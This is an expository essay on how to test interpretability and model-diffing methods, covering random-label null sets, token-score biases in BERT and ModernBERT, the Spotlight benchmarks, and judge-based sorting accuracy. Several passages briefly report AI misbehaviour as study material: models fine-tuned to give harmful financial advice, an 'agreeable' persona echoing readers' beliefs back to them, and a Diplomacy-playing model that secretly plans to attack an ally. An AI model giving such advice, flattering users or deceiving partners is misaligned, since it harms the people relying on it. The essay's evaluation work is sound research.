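Token scores explain a model's output, so their null set needs a model that has learned nothing relevant, either one trained on random labels or one whose weights are still random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that token scores and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and argues for testing findings against explicit alternative hypotheses. The title refers to a similar result in brain imaging, where researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

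A feature description that scores well on a random network may still be true. Even an untrained network represents "bank" differently from "river", so one of its features may be active on "bank". But to claim that training produced a feature, a designer should compare its description's score with the scores from a random network.

Kamp and colleagues used random labels to look for preferences in token scores. They made three datasets of artificial 20-token texts. One contained random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops, another only full stops and commas, and the third punctuation marks in random order without repeats. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 texts from each dataset, with ten random seeds per model. As expected, the models did no better than guessing.

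They then ran six scoring methods on 1,000 test texts and recorded the highest-scoring token in each. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and both gradient methods multiplied by the input. If there were no bias, each position should get 5% of the top scores, and full stops in the second dataset should get half.

To measure a preference, they compared the distribution of top tokens $P$ with an even distribution $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. Its usual definition is

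$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P+Q)$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They also used it to compare each method with the other five and to compare runs with different seeds. The table gives the average distance from an even distribution over the six methods. The ModernBERT averages for words come from the published values for each method.

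| Artificial texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Punctuation marks without repeats | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because BERT has stronger position preferences and ModernBERT has stronger word preferences. Two models are weak evidence of a general rule, especially as these two also differ in size, training data and how they represent position. The trade-off also doesn't hold across scoring methods, since the plain gradient had the strongest preferences of both kinds with BERT on the third dataset.

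The position and word columns use different scales. A method that always chose the first token would score 0.92 for position, but one that always chose the full stop over the comma would score only 0.56 for words. On ModernBERT, integrated gradients scored 0.10 for words in the second dataset, which corresponds to choosing one of the two marks a little over 60% of the time. Random choices would score about 0.02 for position over all ten runs, so LIME's 0.03 on ModernBERT in the third dataset indicates practically no preference.

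The plain gradient stood out most, scoring 0.66 for position on ModernBERT in the second dataset because it strongly favoured the start of the text. Yet in Bastings and colleagues' shortcut tests, the length of the gradient was the best method for BERT on almost every dataset. The two studies may have reduced the gradient to one number in different ways. But a method can also favour the start when there is nothing to find and still pick out a strong cue, so a null set can't replace a test with planted cues.

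### Is it the method or the model?

Random labels make position useless for predicting the label, but a model that has learned nothing useful may still respond more to the first token than to the others. A faithful method should then give that token the highest score.

Kamp and colleagues point out that different methods give different results for the same model, so the model can't be the only source of the preferences. The method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even distribution in all six comparisons of position and four of the six comparisons of words. An outlier is therefore suspect, but it might be the only method that detects what the model does. The designer can check directly by replacing the token at each position in turn and recording how much the output changes.

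They calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the third dataset, and 22 of the 24 averages were within 0.03 of zero. They conclude that these measures can't detect such preferences in a model that has failed to learn its task. But their definition uses the probability of the true label, and the true labels in this dataset are random. Suppose deleting the first token always raises the probability of class 1 by 0.2. The probability of the true label then rises by 0.2 for the half of the texts labelled 1 and falls by 0.2 for the other half, so the average change is zero even though the token matters in every text. Using the model's predicted label would avoid some of this cancellation, and averaging the absolute changes would avoid all of it.

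Recording only the top token is another limitation, because every text has one even if all the scores are tiny. If the designer also records the size of the scores, a method can show that nothing in the text mattered much.

### Natural sentences in every order

The follow-up used natural English sentences, some of which state a cause with words such as "because" or "depends on". Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and each set of three appeared in all six possible orders. Both models classified the texts almost perfectly, with F1 above 0.98.

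If one of the three sentences dominates the prediction wherever it is placed, the top token should fall in each position a third of the time. On BERT, the top token fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. On ModernBERT, position preferences were very weak for non-causal texts (0.01 to 0.03), but for causal texts they ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP. A value of 0.11 could mean that one position gets about 45% of the top tokens instead of 33%.

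Because every text appears in every order, a difference between positions can't come from the sentences themselves. The test on story and science passages, discussed earlier with planted cues, lacked this control. However, any one of the three causal sentences is enough to identify the label, so BERT may really rely more on the last one. Replacing each causal sentence with a non-causal one would show whether it does.

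In the causal texts, the outlier changed from the plain gradient to integrated gradients for BERT and SHAP for ModernBERT. A designer therefore can't assume that a method's preferences measured on artificial text will be the same elsewhere.

### Counting what the patterns suggest

Hedderich and colleagues also applied Spotlight to real prompts, using Premise to find the patterns. There was no answer key, so they checked some of the patterns by counting the property that each one suggested.

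They asked two Llama models for 500 short stories about a doctor's day, with the doctor unnamed, called "Dr. Smith" or called "Dr. Li". After Premise reported pronouns, they counted the doctors' genders.

| Prompt | Men, Llama 2 | Men, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| a doctor | 27% | 14% |
| Dr. Smith | 99.8% | 69% |
| Dr. Li | 56% | 21% |

The counts confirm that both the name and the model affect the doctor's gender. Pronouns can be a poor guide to that gender. The pattern {She, she} occurs in 19 of Llama 2's Dr. Smith stories, but only one of those doctors is a woman. In the other 18, the pronouns presumably refer to someone else, such as a patient.

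Their other experiment used 500 statements of opinion from a dataset by Shu and colleagues. The researchers asked Llama 2 whether each statement was true or false, varying only the formatting of the prompt. They sorted the answers by searching for set phrases and reading the unclear ones. When two vertical lines separated the parts of the prompt, the model disagreed with 92% of the statements.

| Formatting | Agrees | Disagrees | Neither | Contains "True" | Contains "False" |
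|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New line | 201 | 296 | 3 | 194 | 296 |
| Double bar | 28 | 462 | 10 | 14 | 447 |
| New line and extra space | 273 | 219 | 8 | 172 | 89 |

Premise correctly identified the shift, but the token counts overstate part of it. "False" appears in 89% of the answers with the double bar and 18% with the extra space, while the share of answers that actually disagree falls only from 92% to 44%. Capitalisation probably explains the gap, since an answer such as "I think the statement is false" does not contain "False". The pattern {I, think} occurs in 83 answers with the extra space and 24 with the double bar.

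Anyone who reports a pattern should therefore count the property it suggests as well as the tokens. The counts can also catch wrong descriptions of real patterns, such as two in the main text of the Spotlight paper. The text says that 56% of Llama 2's Dr. Li stories were about women, but 56% was the share of men. It also says that most of the cardiologists were in stories set in Houston, but the table of counts lists 323 in New York stories and 154 in Houston ones.

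### Confirming rare patterns on fresh outputs

Counting the same 500 texts again can't rule out chance, but this hardly matters for frequent patterns. For example, the shift in {He, he} from 142 stories with "a doctor" to 498 with "Dr. Smith" has a $z$ of more than 20.

Rare patterns are less certain. {Mount, Sinai, Hospital,} occurs in 17 of 500 stories about a New York doctor and none about a Houston doctor, and {Texas, Heart, Institute,} shows the reverse. Both differences are almost certainly real, since each hospital is in the right city. But the Bonferroni correction for 5,000 tokens requires a p-value below 0.00001. With 500 texts per group, a pattern absent from one group must occur in at least 18 texts of the other to meet that threshold, so both patterns narrowly fail. Correcting for the much larger number of possible three-token patterns would make the threshold even stricter.

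The designer can avoid this by generating another 500 stories per city and testing only the patterns already found. With 40 patterns, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00125, and a repeat of 17 against none would pass easily. The new stories also provide a null set. Comparing the two sets of New York stories shows how many patterns Premise reports when the prompt is the same. Hedderich and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

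For the opinion statements, the null comparison should run the same 500 statements twice with the same formatting. Splitting one set of answers in half would put different statements in each group, so the groups would differ in some topics by chance.

Real outputs also contain differences that nobody would think to plant. When the researchers switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, the share of Dr. Li stories with {breakfast, oatmeal} rose from 0% to 61%. In another experiment, 41 of 500 answers to a prompt with an "agreeable" persona told the reader what the reader believed, instead of giving the persona's view. Someone who read only ten of the 500 answers would have more than a 40% chance of missing this failure.

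These results can't give Premise's recall, because nobody knows how many differences it missed. They don't give its precision either, because the paper discusses only a selection of the patterns. A designer could estimate precision by drawing a random sample of patterns from the full list and checking each sampled pattern on fresh texts.

### The user study

Patterns are only useful if people can interpret them. Hedderich and colleagues tested this with 50 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 47. Each person compared two pairs of text groups, with ten texts of about 30 words in each group. Only one pair came with a token pattern, and the researchers randomised the order and which pair had the pattern. They told participants that there might be no difference between the groups, one difference or several. The person who marked the answers didn't know whether a pattern had been shown.

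In the doctor scenario, the texts described either Dr. Smith or Dr. Li. The target difference was gender, and the pattern was {her}. In the harvest scenario, all the texts came from a prompt about a farmer in the US. The researchers replaced the crops by hand in one group so that only that group mentioned maize and beans. The pattern was {maize, beans}.

| | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
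|---|---|---|
| Found the gender difference | under 60% | significantly more (p < 0.05) |
| Found the crop difference | 25% | significantly more (p < 0.01) |
| Reported a false difference (harvest) | 54% | 43% |
| Average time, doctor | 208 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Average time, harvest | 301 seconds | 207 seconds |

With about 23 people in each condition, significance at the 0.01 level means at least about 58% must have found the crop difference with the pattern, more than double the rate without it. Participants also rated the task as significantly easier with patterns but did not report significantly less effort or more confidence.

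Apart from the crops, the harvest texts are a null set for people. Some participants reported other differences, such as hard work, machinery or the size of the farm. Some of them may have described the twenty texts accurately, since machinery could by chance have come up more often in one group of ten. If so, they mistook an accident for a general difference, as a method does when it fails on a null set. With so few participants, the drop to 43% with the pattern could easily be due to chance.

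The study can't show whether Spotlight helps people discover differences, because the researchers chose the target difference in advance and displayed only that difference's pattern. In practice, a user gets a list of patterns that may include chance findings. For the crops, the pattern also nearly gives the answer, since a participant could correctly write "group 1 mentions maize and beans more often" without reading the texts. And because Premise had found the patterns in 100 texts per group, participants with a pattern had evidence from far more texts than those without one.

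A version with false patterns would test this better. Some participants could see a pattern that Premise had reported on a null set, displayed exactly like a real one. If they reported a difference as often as participants shown a correct pattern, that would suggest people trust whatever the tool displays. If they checked the texts and rejected the pattern, Spotlight's false findings would do less harm.

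## Comparing kinds of explanation without favouring one

Methods for explaining how two prompts differ may report sets of tokens, list descriptions of internal features, or have a language model write a sentence. Comparing these fairly is harder than comparing two methods that both report tokens. A test set can favour one kind of explanation because the answer key uses its vocabulary, because the success criterion suits its output, because the designer left out the alternatives, or because the people who developed a method also built the test. These biases can arise without dishonesty, and all of them affect the Spotlight benchmarks to some extent.

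### Construction bias in the Spotlight benchmarks

The answer keys in all three benchmarks consist of tokens, so a correct sentence such as "The second group of emails is casual" matches nothing in them. Hedderich and colleagues say that their benchmarks don't cover high-level topics, information density or the order of a text. They add that replacement may be unable to represent some of these differences, and that data mining methods in particular, including their own, might struggle with differences that don't consist of tokens. They leave tests of such differences to future work.

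The success criteria favour different methods in different benchmarks. Strict matching on the emails disadvantages c-tf-idf, while the lenient pass rule for the doctor stories favours it. The bias is more direct in deletion tests, where no method can beat leave-one-out if the test deletes one token.

Only the doctor benchmark included the language models, and there GPT-4o and the larger Llama beat Premise with ten stories per group. The tests on emails and film reviews didn't compare Premise with any method that writes sentences. Leaving out test items can skew a comparison in the same way as leaving out methods. The filter for SAEVerbalizer, for example, removed features with no obvious pattern, which are the hardest to describe briefly.

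Finally, two of Premise's developers helped build the benchmarks, and the team then chose Premise as the method for Spotlight based on those benchmarks.

### Do methods do better on their designers' own tests?

The best direct evidence on this comes from biostatistics. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined four papers that each introduced a new method. Two of the methods group cancer patients into subtypes, and two find genes whose activity differs between conditions. They reproduced each paper's results, then tested each method using the data sets, competing methods and performance measures from the other paper on the same task. Three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's setup, mainly because of the different data sets.

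The two cancer papers show how much freedom a designer has in setting up a comparison. One used 34 data sets and three competing methods, and the other used ten data sets and nine competing methods. Only one competing method appeared in both papers, and it could form at most 5 clusters in one and 15 in the other.

Nießl and colleagues consider causes besides self-interest. Developers may know better how to run their own method, or may have built it for a different kind of data. The sample of four methods is small and unusual, because the researchers needed public code that still ran, and most of the papers they considered didn't provide it.

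### What the benchmarks can still establish

The Spotlight benchmarks have a good defence. Replacing words gives the designer exact control over how the groups differ. The tasks are also realistic, because people who compare prompts care about gender bias, formality and sentiment.

PySubgroup, Cortana and c-tf-idf report tokens, as Premise does, but all three scored zero on the emails, where Premise scored 0.37. An answer key written in tokens can't explain that gap, although the strict matching rule may explain part of it. The benchmarks also didn't always favour Premise. It missed the weakest gender difference, which c-tf-idf found, and PySubgroup beat it on film-review words of medium frequency.

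The first kind of bias is therefore unlikely to distort the ranking of token methods, but the benchmarks can't show whether tokens explain a difference better than sentences do.

### A verdict that changed with the evaluation

Jiang and colleagues compared the responses of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of nine other models each. They also compared a fine-tuned model with its original, and one model's responses under different system prompts. For their own method, they took the 200 features whose frequency differed most between the groups, rewrote the feature descriptions, and had a language model summarise them into at most ten hypotheses. For the two baselines, they had a language model describe how the responses to each prompt differed, then summarised or clustered these descriptions.

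A language model judge checked every response for each hypothesised property. The score was the share of the target model's responses with the property minus the other model's share. When there were several other models, the score used the one with the highest share. For example, Grok-4 politely offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which had the next highest share.

On average, the feature method's hypotheses had larger differences than either baseline's, and the method used roughly an eighth to half as many tokens. It also covered more of the target's distinctive responses when there were many models to compare, but its coverage was similar or slightly worse with only two groups.

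The criterion suits the feature method, which selects features by how much their frequency differs and is then tested on how much the frequency of the resulting property differs. The baselines describe one set of responses at a time and never count a property over all the responses. Counting may well be a real advantage, but another method could do best on a test that measures something else.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a better baseline and new measures. Their language-model method grouped the descriptions with a different clustering algorithm and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions pointed to the same model. They tested every hypothesis on 500 prompts that neither method had used. For each prompt, the judge saw both responses and chose the one that showed the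 behaviour more strongly, or neither.

Let $n$ be the number of prompts. Frequency $f$ is the share of prompts for which the judge chose a response, and accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the hypothesis:

$$f = \frac{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}{n}, \qquad \text{acc} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

A score like the one that Jiang and colleagues used combines the two:

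$$\frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{n} = f\,(2\,\text{acc} - 1)$$

A behaviour that occurs in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that occurs in every case and identifies the right model 55% of the time. An auditor would want to treat these two behaviours very differently.

On the new measures, Kempf and colleagues found the two methods comparable overall. The clearest difference was in abstraction, which three language models rated from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (broad behaviour). The language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three experiments, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the feature method. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language-model method's explanation was that the model "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The feature method's explanation was an increase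 in table syntax, specifically the "pipe" and "hyphen" characters. Both explanations describe the same change, but if the answer key had been written in the vocabulary of one method, the other method's explanation would have been marked wrong.

Although the two methods were described as "comparable", the feature method's hypotheses were more accurate on the two Gemini versions, averaging 72.3% against 63.4% for the language-model method. The interestingness rating could lower the scores of token explanations, because its instructions penalise hypotheses that are purely about style unless they clearly matter.

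A third method, which looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, also found mainly formatting differences. For example, one Gemini version began mathematical formulas with two dollar signs and the other with one. This supports the view that token-by-token methods tend to produce low-level explanations, even without a sparse autoencoder.

We can't say why the verdict changed, because the baseline and the measures changed together. Kempf and colleagues also used different models and prompts, and changed the feature method to read the prompt along with the response and produce 40 hypotheses instead of ten. (Neel Nanda is an author of both papers, so the change doesn't look like a dispute between rival teams.) A designer could separate the effects of the baseline and the measures by scoring both baselines with both sets of measures on the same responses. Part of this needs no new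 judgements, because the combined score can be calculated from frequency and accuracy.

### One trait found, one missed

Two of the experiments by Kempf and colleagues had a known answer because they used models fine-tuned to have a particular trait. The first used a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Both methods identified the model's harmful advice. The language-model method explicitly described the advice as harmful, while the feature method described it as "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". Only the language-model method reported that the answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

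The second was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, but both reported shorter and less detailed answers with occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the training.

A score of zero for both methods would be misleading here. The model did show the trait when the researchers asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts in the comparison were likely to reveal it. The researchers generated 200 more responses to each of the 57 from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The manipulation check failed because the trait hardly appeared in the texts, so no method that uses only the texts could have been expected to find it.

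### Crossing methods with differences

This table uses invented scores to show how to read the results of a crossed design.

| Method | Token edits | Topic shifts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token method | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Language-model method | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

A designer who planted only token edits would say that the token method is better by 0.3. One who planted only topic shifts would say that the language-model method is better by 0.4. The interaction measures how much the gap between the methods depends on the kind of difference:

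$$(0.9 - 0.6) - (0.4 - 0.8) = 0.7$$

The language-model method has the higher average, but only because the two columns count equally. If a share $w$ of the differences a user meets are token edits, the token method's expected score is $0.4 + 0.5w$ and the language-model method's is $0.8 - 0.2w$. The token method is better when $w$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. Nobody knows that share for real prompts, so a designer should publish the whole table rather than an average.

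An interaction doesn't always mean that the methods have different strengths. Suppose one method scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two kinds of difference, and another scores 0.8 and 0.3. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.2, but this may only be because scores near 1 have little room to differ. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the two gaps are almost identical (0.81 and 0.85). The evidence is stronger when each method scores higher on one of the two kinds, because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can change that.

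The columns should differ only in the kind of difference they test. The designer should use the same base texts and group sizes throughout, and plant each difference at the same rates, such as 50% in one group and 80% in the other. If the token edits occur in every text and the topic shift in only a few, the table compares strong differences with weak ones. Following Nießl and colleagues, the developers of each method could also build one column, so that every method is tested on at least one column that its own developers didn't design.

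No published study appears to have tested all the main kinds of explanation on all the main kinds of planted difference. The planted tests by Jiang and colleagues are a small version of this comparison, covering film genres and tones but not token edits. GPT-5 scored higher than feature descriptions on genres (0.90 against 0.75) and slightly lower on tones (0.78 against 0.80). The interaction, which is the difference between GPT-5's leads on the two tests, is therefore 0.17. However, there were only 13 tones, and if the number of genres was similar and the grades were independent, the standard error of the interaction could be around 0.2, so the change in which method scored higher may be due to chance.

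### Sorting unseen texts

A crossed design still needs a score that means the same thing in every cell. If the designer scores token edits by exact matching and topic shifts with a lenient judge, the scoring alone can create an interaction. One solution is to measure how well an explanation helps someone sort unseen texts into their groups. The designer holds back some texts from both groups, gives a sorter the explanation and one text at a time, and counts how often the sorter names the right group. This test works for token patterns, feature descriptions and sentences, and it doesn't need an answer key.

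The highest possible score is often surprisingly low. Suppose a trait occurs in 50% of the texts in group 1 and 80% of those in group 2, and the groups are otherwise alike. The best rule assigns texts with the trait to group 2 and the others to group 1. With equally large groups, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\,(p_2 + 1 - p_1) = \tfrac12\,(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.65$$

A perfect explanation therefore reaches only 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If the trait is a hospital setting, the word "patient" occurs in 32.5% of one group of texts and 49% of the other because of topic dilution, so looking for that word alone reaches 58%. Looking for either "patient" or "nurse" raises this to about 60%, if the two words occur independently within each topic.

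Reporting the share of the possible improvement makes it easier to compare the columns of a crossed design. "Patient" achieves about 8 of the possible 15 points, or 55%. The designer needs about 800 unseen texts for each explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 58% and 65% at the usual 5% level. Fewer may be enough if both explanations sort the same texts.

Sorting accuracy also gives credit for true differences missing from the answer key. In the Spotlight emails, a method that reported more exclamation marks in the informal group would score above 50%, although {!} is an error under the published key.

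However, sorting accuracy does not measure how much a difference matters, as Kempf and colleagues' figures show. If a sorter sees one response from each model and guesses whenever the judge answered "neither", its accuracy is $\tfrac12 + f\,(\text{acc} - \tfrac12)$.

| Model | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 51.7% |
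| Qwen | gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 86.5% |
| Gemini | uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemini | uses pipe and hyphen characters | 9.2% | 95.7% | 54.2% |

The two descriptions of the tables differ by only five or six pairs in 500, so the measure treats the two vocabularies almost equally, as it should. But it ranks the most important fact about the Qwen model far below the length of the model's answers. For planted differences, a designer should also record whether the explanation names the planted trait. For real outputs, the designer should report frequency and accuracy separately, so that a rare but reliable difference remains visible.

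Sorting accuracy is closely related to an older measure from Zhong and colleagues, who count a hypothesis as valid if it is true more often of one group than of the other. They use a language model to predict what human judges would say about each text. For a yes-or-no property, the difference between the two rates is the same $p_2 - p_1$ that determines sorting accuracy. But their filter, which requires a p-value of at most 0.001, runs on the same part of the data from which the model proposes hypotheses. Unseen texts are a stricter test, because a hypothesis that fits a chance pattern in the original texts gets no benefit from that pattern on new ones.

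### When the sample is chosen to fit the explanation

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a form of sorting to compare explanations of how a model changes as it learns to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. Three language-model judges were given two 250-token samples, one from early in training and one from late, and picked the later one. They did this once without the explanation and once with it, so the researchers could measure how much it improved on the judges' unaided guesses.

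A hypothesis counted as significant if it raised accuracy with a p-value below 0.05. This was true of 90% of the hypotheses based on groups of related features, 45% of those based on single features, and 21% of those that a language model wrote from summaries of the games. The single-feature and summary hypotheses that the paper lists as examples all have p-values above 0.05, so it's unclear which ones were significant.

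The choice of samples could explain much of the gap. In the version behind these figures, the sample that should fit the hypothesis came from texts where the feature was active, while the other was random. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of samples both early and late in training. If the late sample always contains the feature, a judge who recognises it will be right 99.5% of the time, even though the feature doesn't distinguish early from late. The researchers had already selected features correlated with the training step, so the differences may well be real, but this version mainly tests whether a judge can recognise a feature from its description. Yan and colleagues also ran a version with two random samples, which is fairer.

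The short samples put the summaries at a further disadvantage. A complete game record has about 50,000 tokens, so a sample of about 250 tokens contains 0.5% of it. A reader can notice a model correcting itself with "Wait" in a sample that short, but not that the model is proposing a pact while secretly planning to attack the same player. A designer should make the samples long enough for every kind of explanation under test, or repeat the test at several lengths.

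### The judge's own bias

Using a language model to sort texts can favour one kind of explanation even when the samples are fair. Suppose one explanation is the word "patient" and the other is the sentence "the text takes place in a hospital". A program can check for the word without error, but a language model has to judge the setting. If the model recognises 90% of hospital stories but wrongly accepts 10% of the others, the sentence's accuracy falls from 65% to 62%, and it loses nearly half of its lead over the word.

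Using the judge for both kinds of explanation creates the opposite problem. A judge that reads "the word *patient* is more common in group 2" may guess that the difference is about hospitals and sort by topic instead, so the word gets credit for the judge's inference. This is reasonable when measuring what a reader could do with the explanation, but not when measuring what the tokens themselves capture. Running both the program and the judge on token patterns shows how much the judge adds.

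The judge may also share biases with a model used in one of the methods. In the study by Kempf and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the differences for the language-model method and later judged both methods' hypotheses. It also wrote the feature method's hypotheses, but the features came from a Llama model. Any difference that Gemini tends to report, real or not, could therefore help the language-model method both in finding differences and in judging hypotheses. Using a judge from another developer would make this less likely.

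Judges are also inconsistent. Two travel articles in the same study recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and the judge decided that only one assumed a female reader. Kempf and colleagues guarded against two simpler biases by randomly swapping the order of the responses and not telling the judge which model a hypothesis was supposed to fit. Shuffling the explanations between comparisons, as in the tests of feature descriptions, would show whether the judge uses them at all.

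The designer must limit the length of explanations. A list of 300 words with a weight for each could sort texts better than any sentence, but readers would learn little from it. Giving every method the same word limit, and repeating the test with several limits, shows which kind of explanation is best at each length.

A judge's success doesn't guarantee that people can use an explanation. Three experts who didn't know which method had produced each Diplomacy hypothesis gave high ratings to the summaries that did worst with the judges. In a separate user study, Yan and colleagues found that most of the summary hypotheses, and even some features that had seemed interesting and helpful, could be "worse than useless" to people. If the explanations are for human auditors, people should sort at least some of the texts.

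Sorting suits some token-based explanations better than others. For feature descriptions, detection is already a sorting test, in which the two groups are texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. But token scores explain a single output, so there are no groups to sort. The nearest equivalent is to ask the sorter which of several edits would change the model's answer, and the result would again depend on which edits were chosen.
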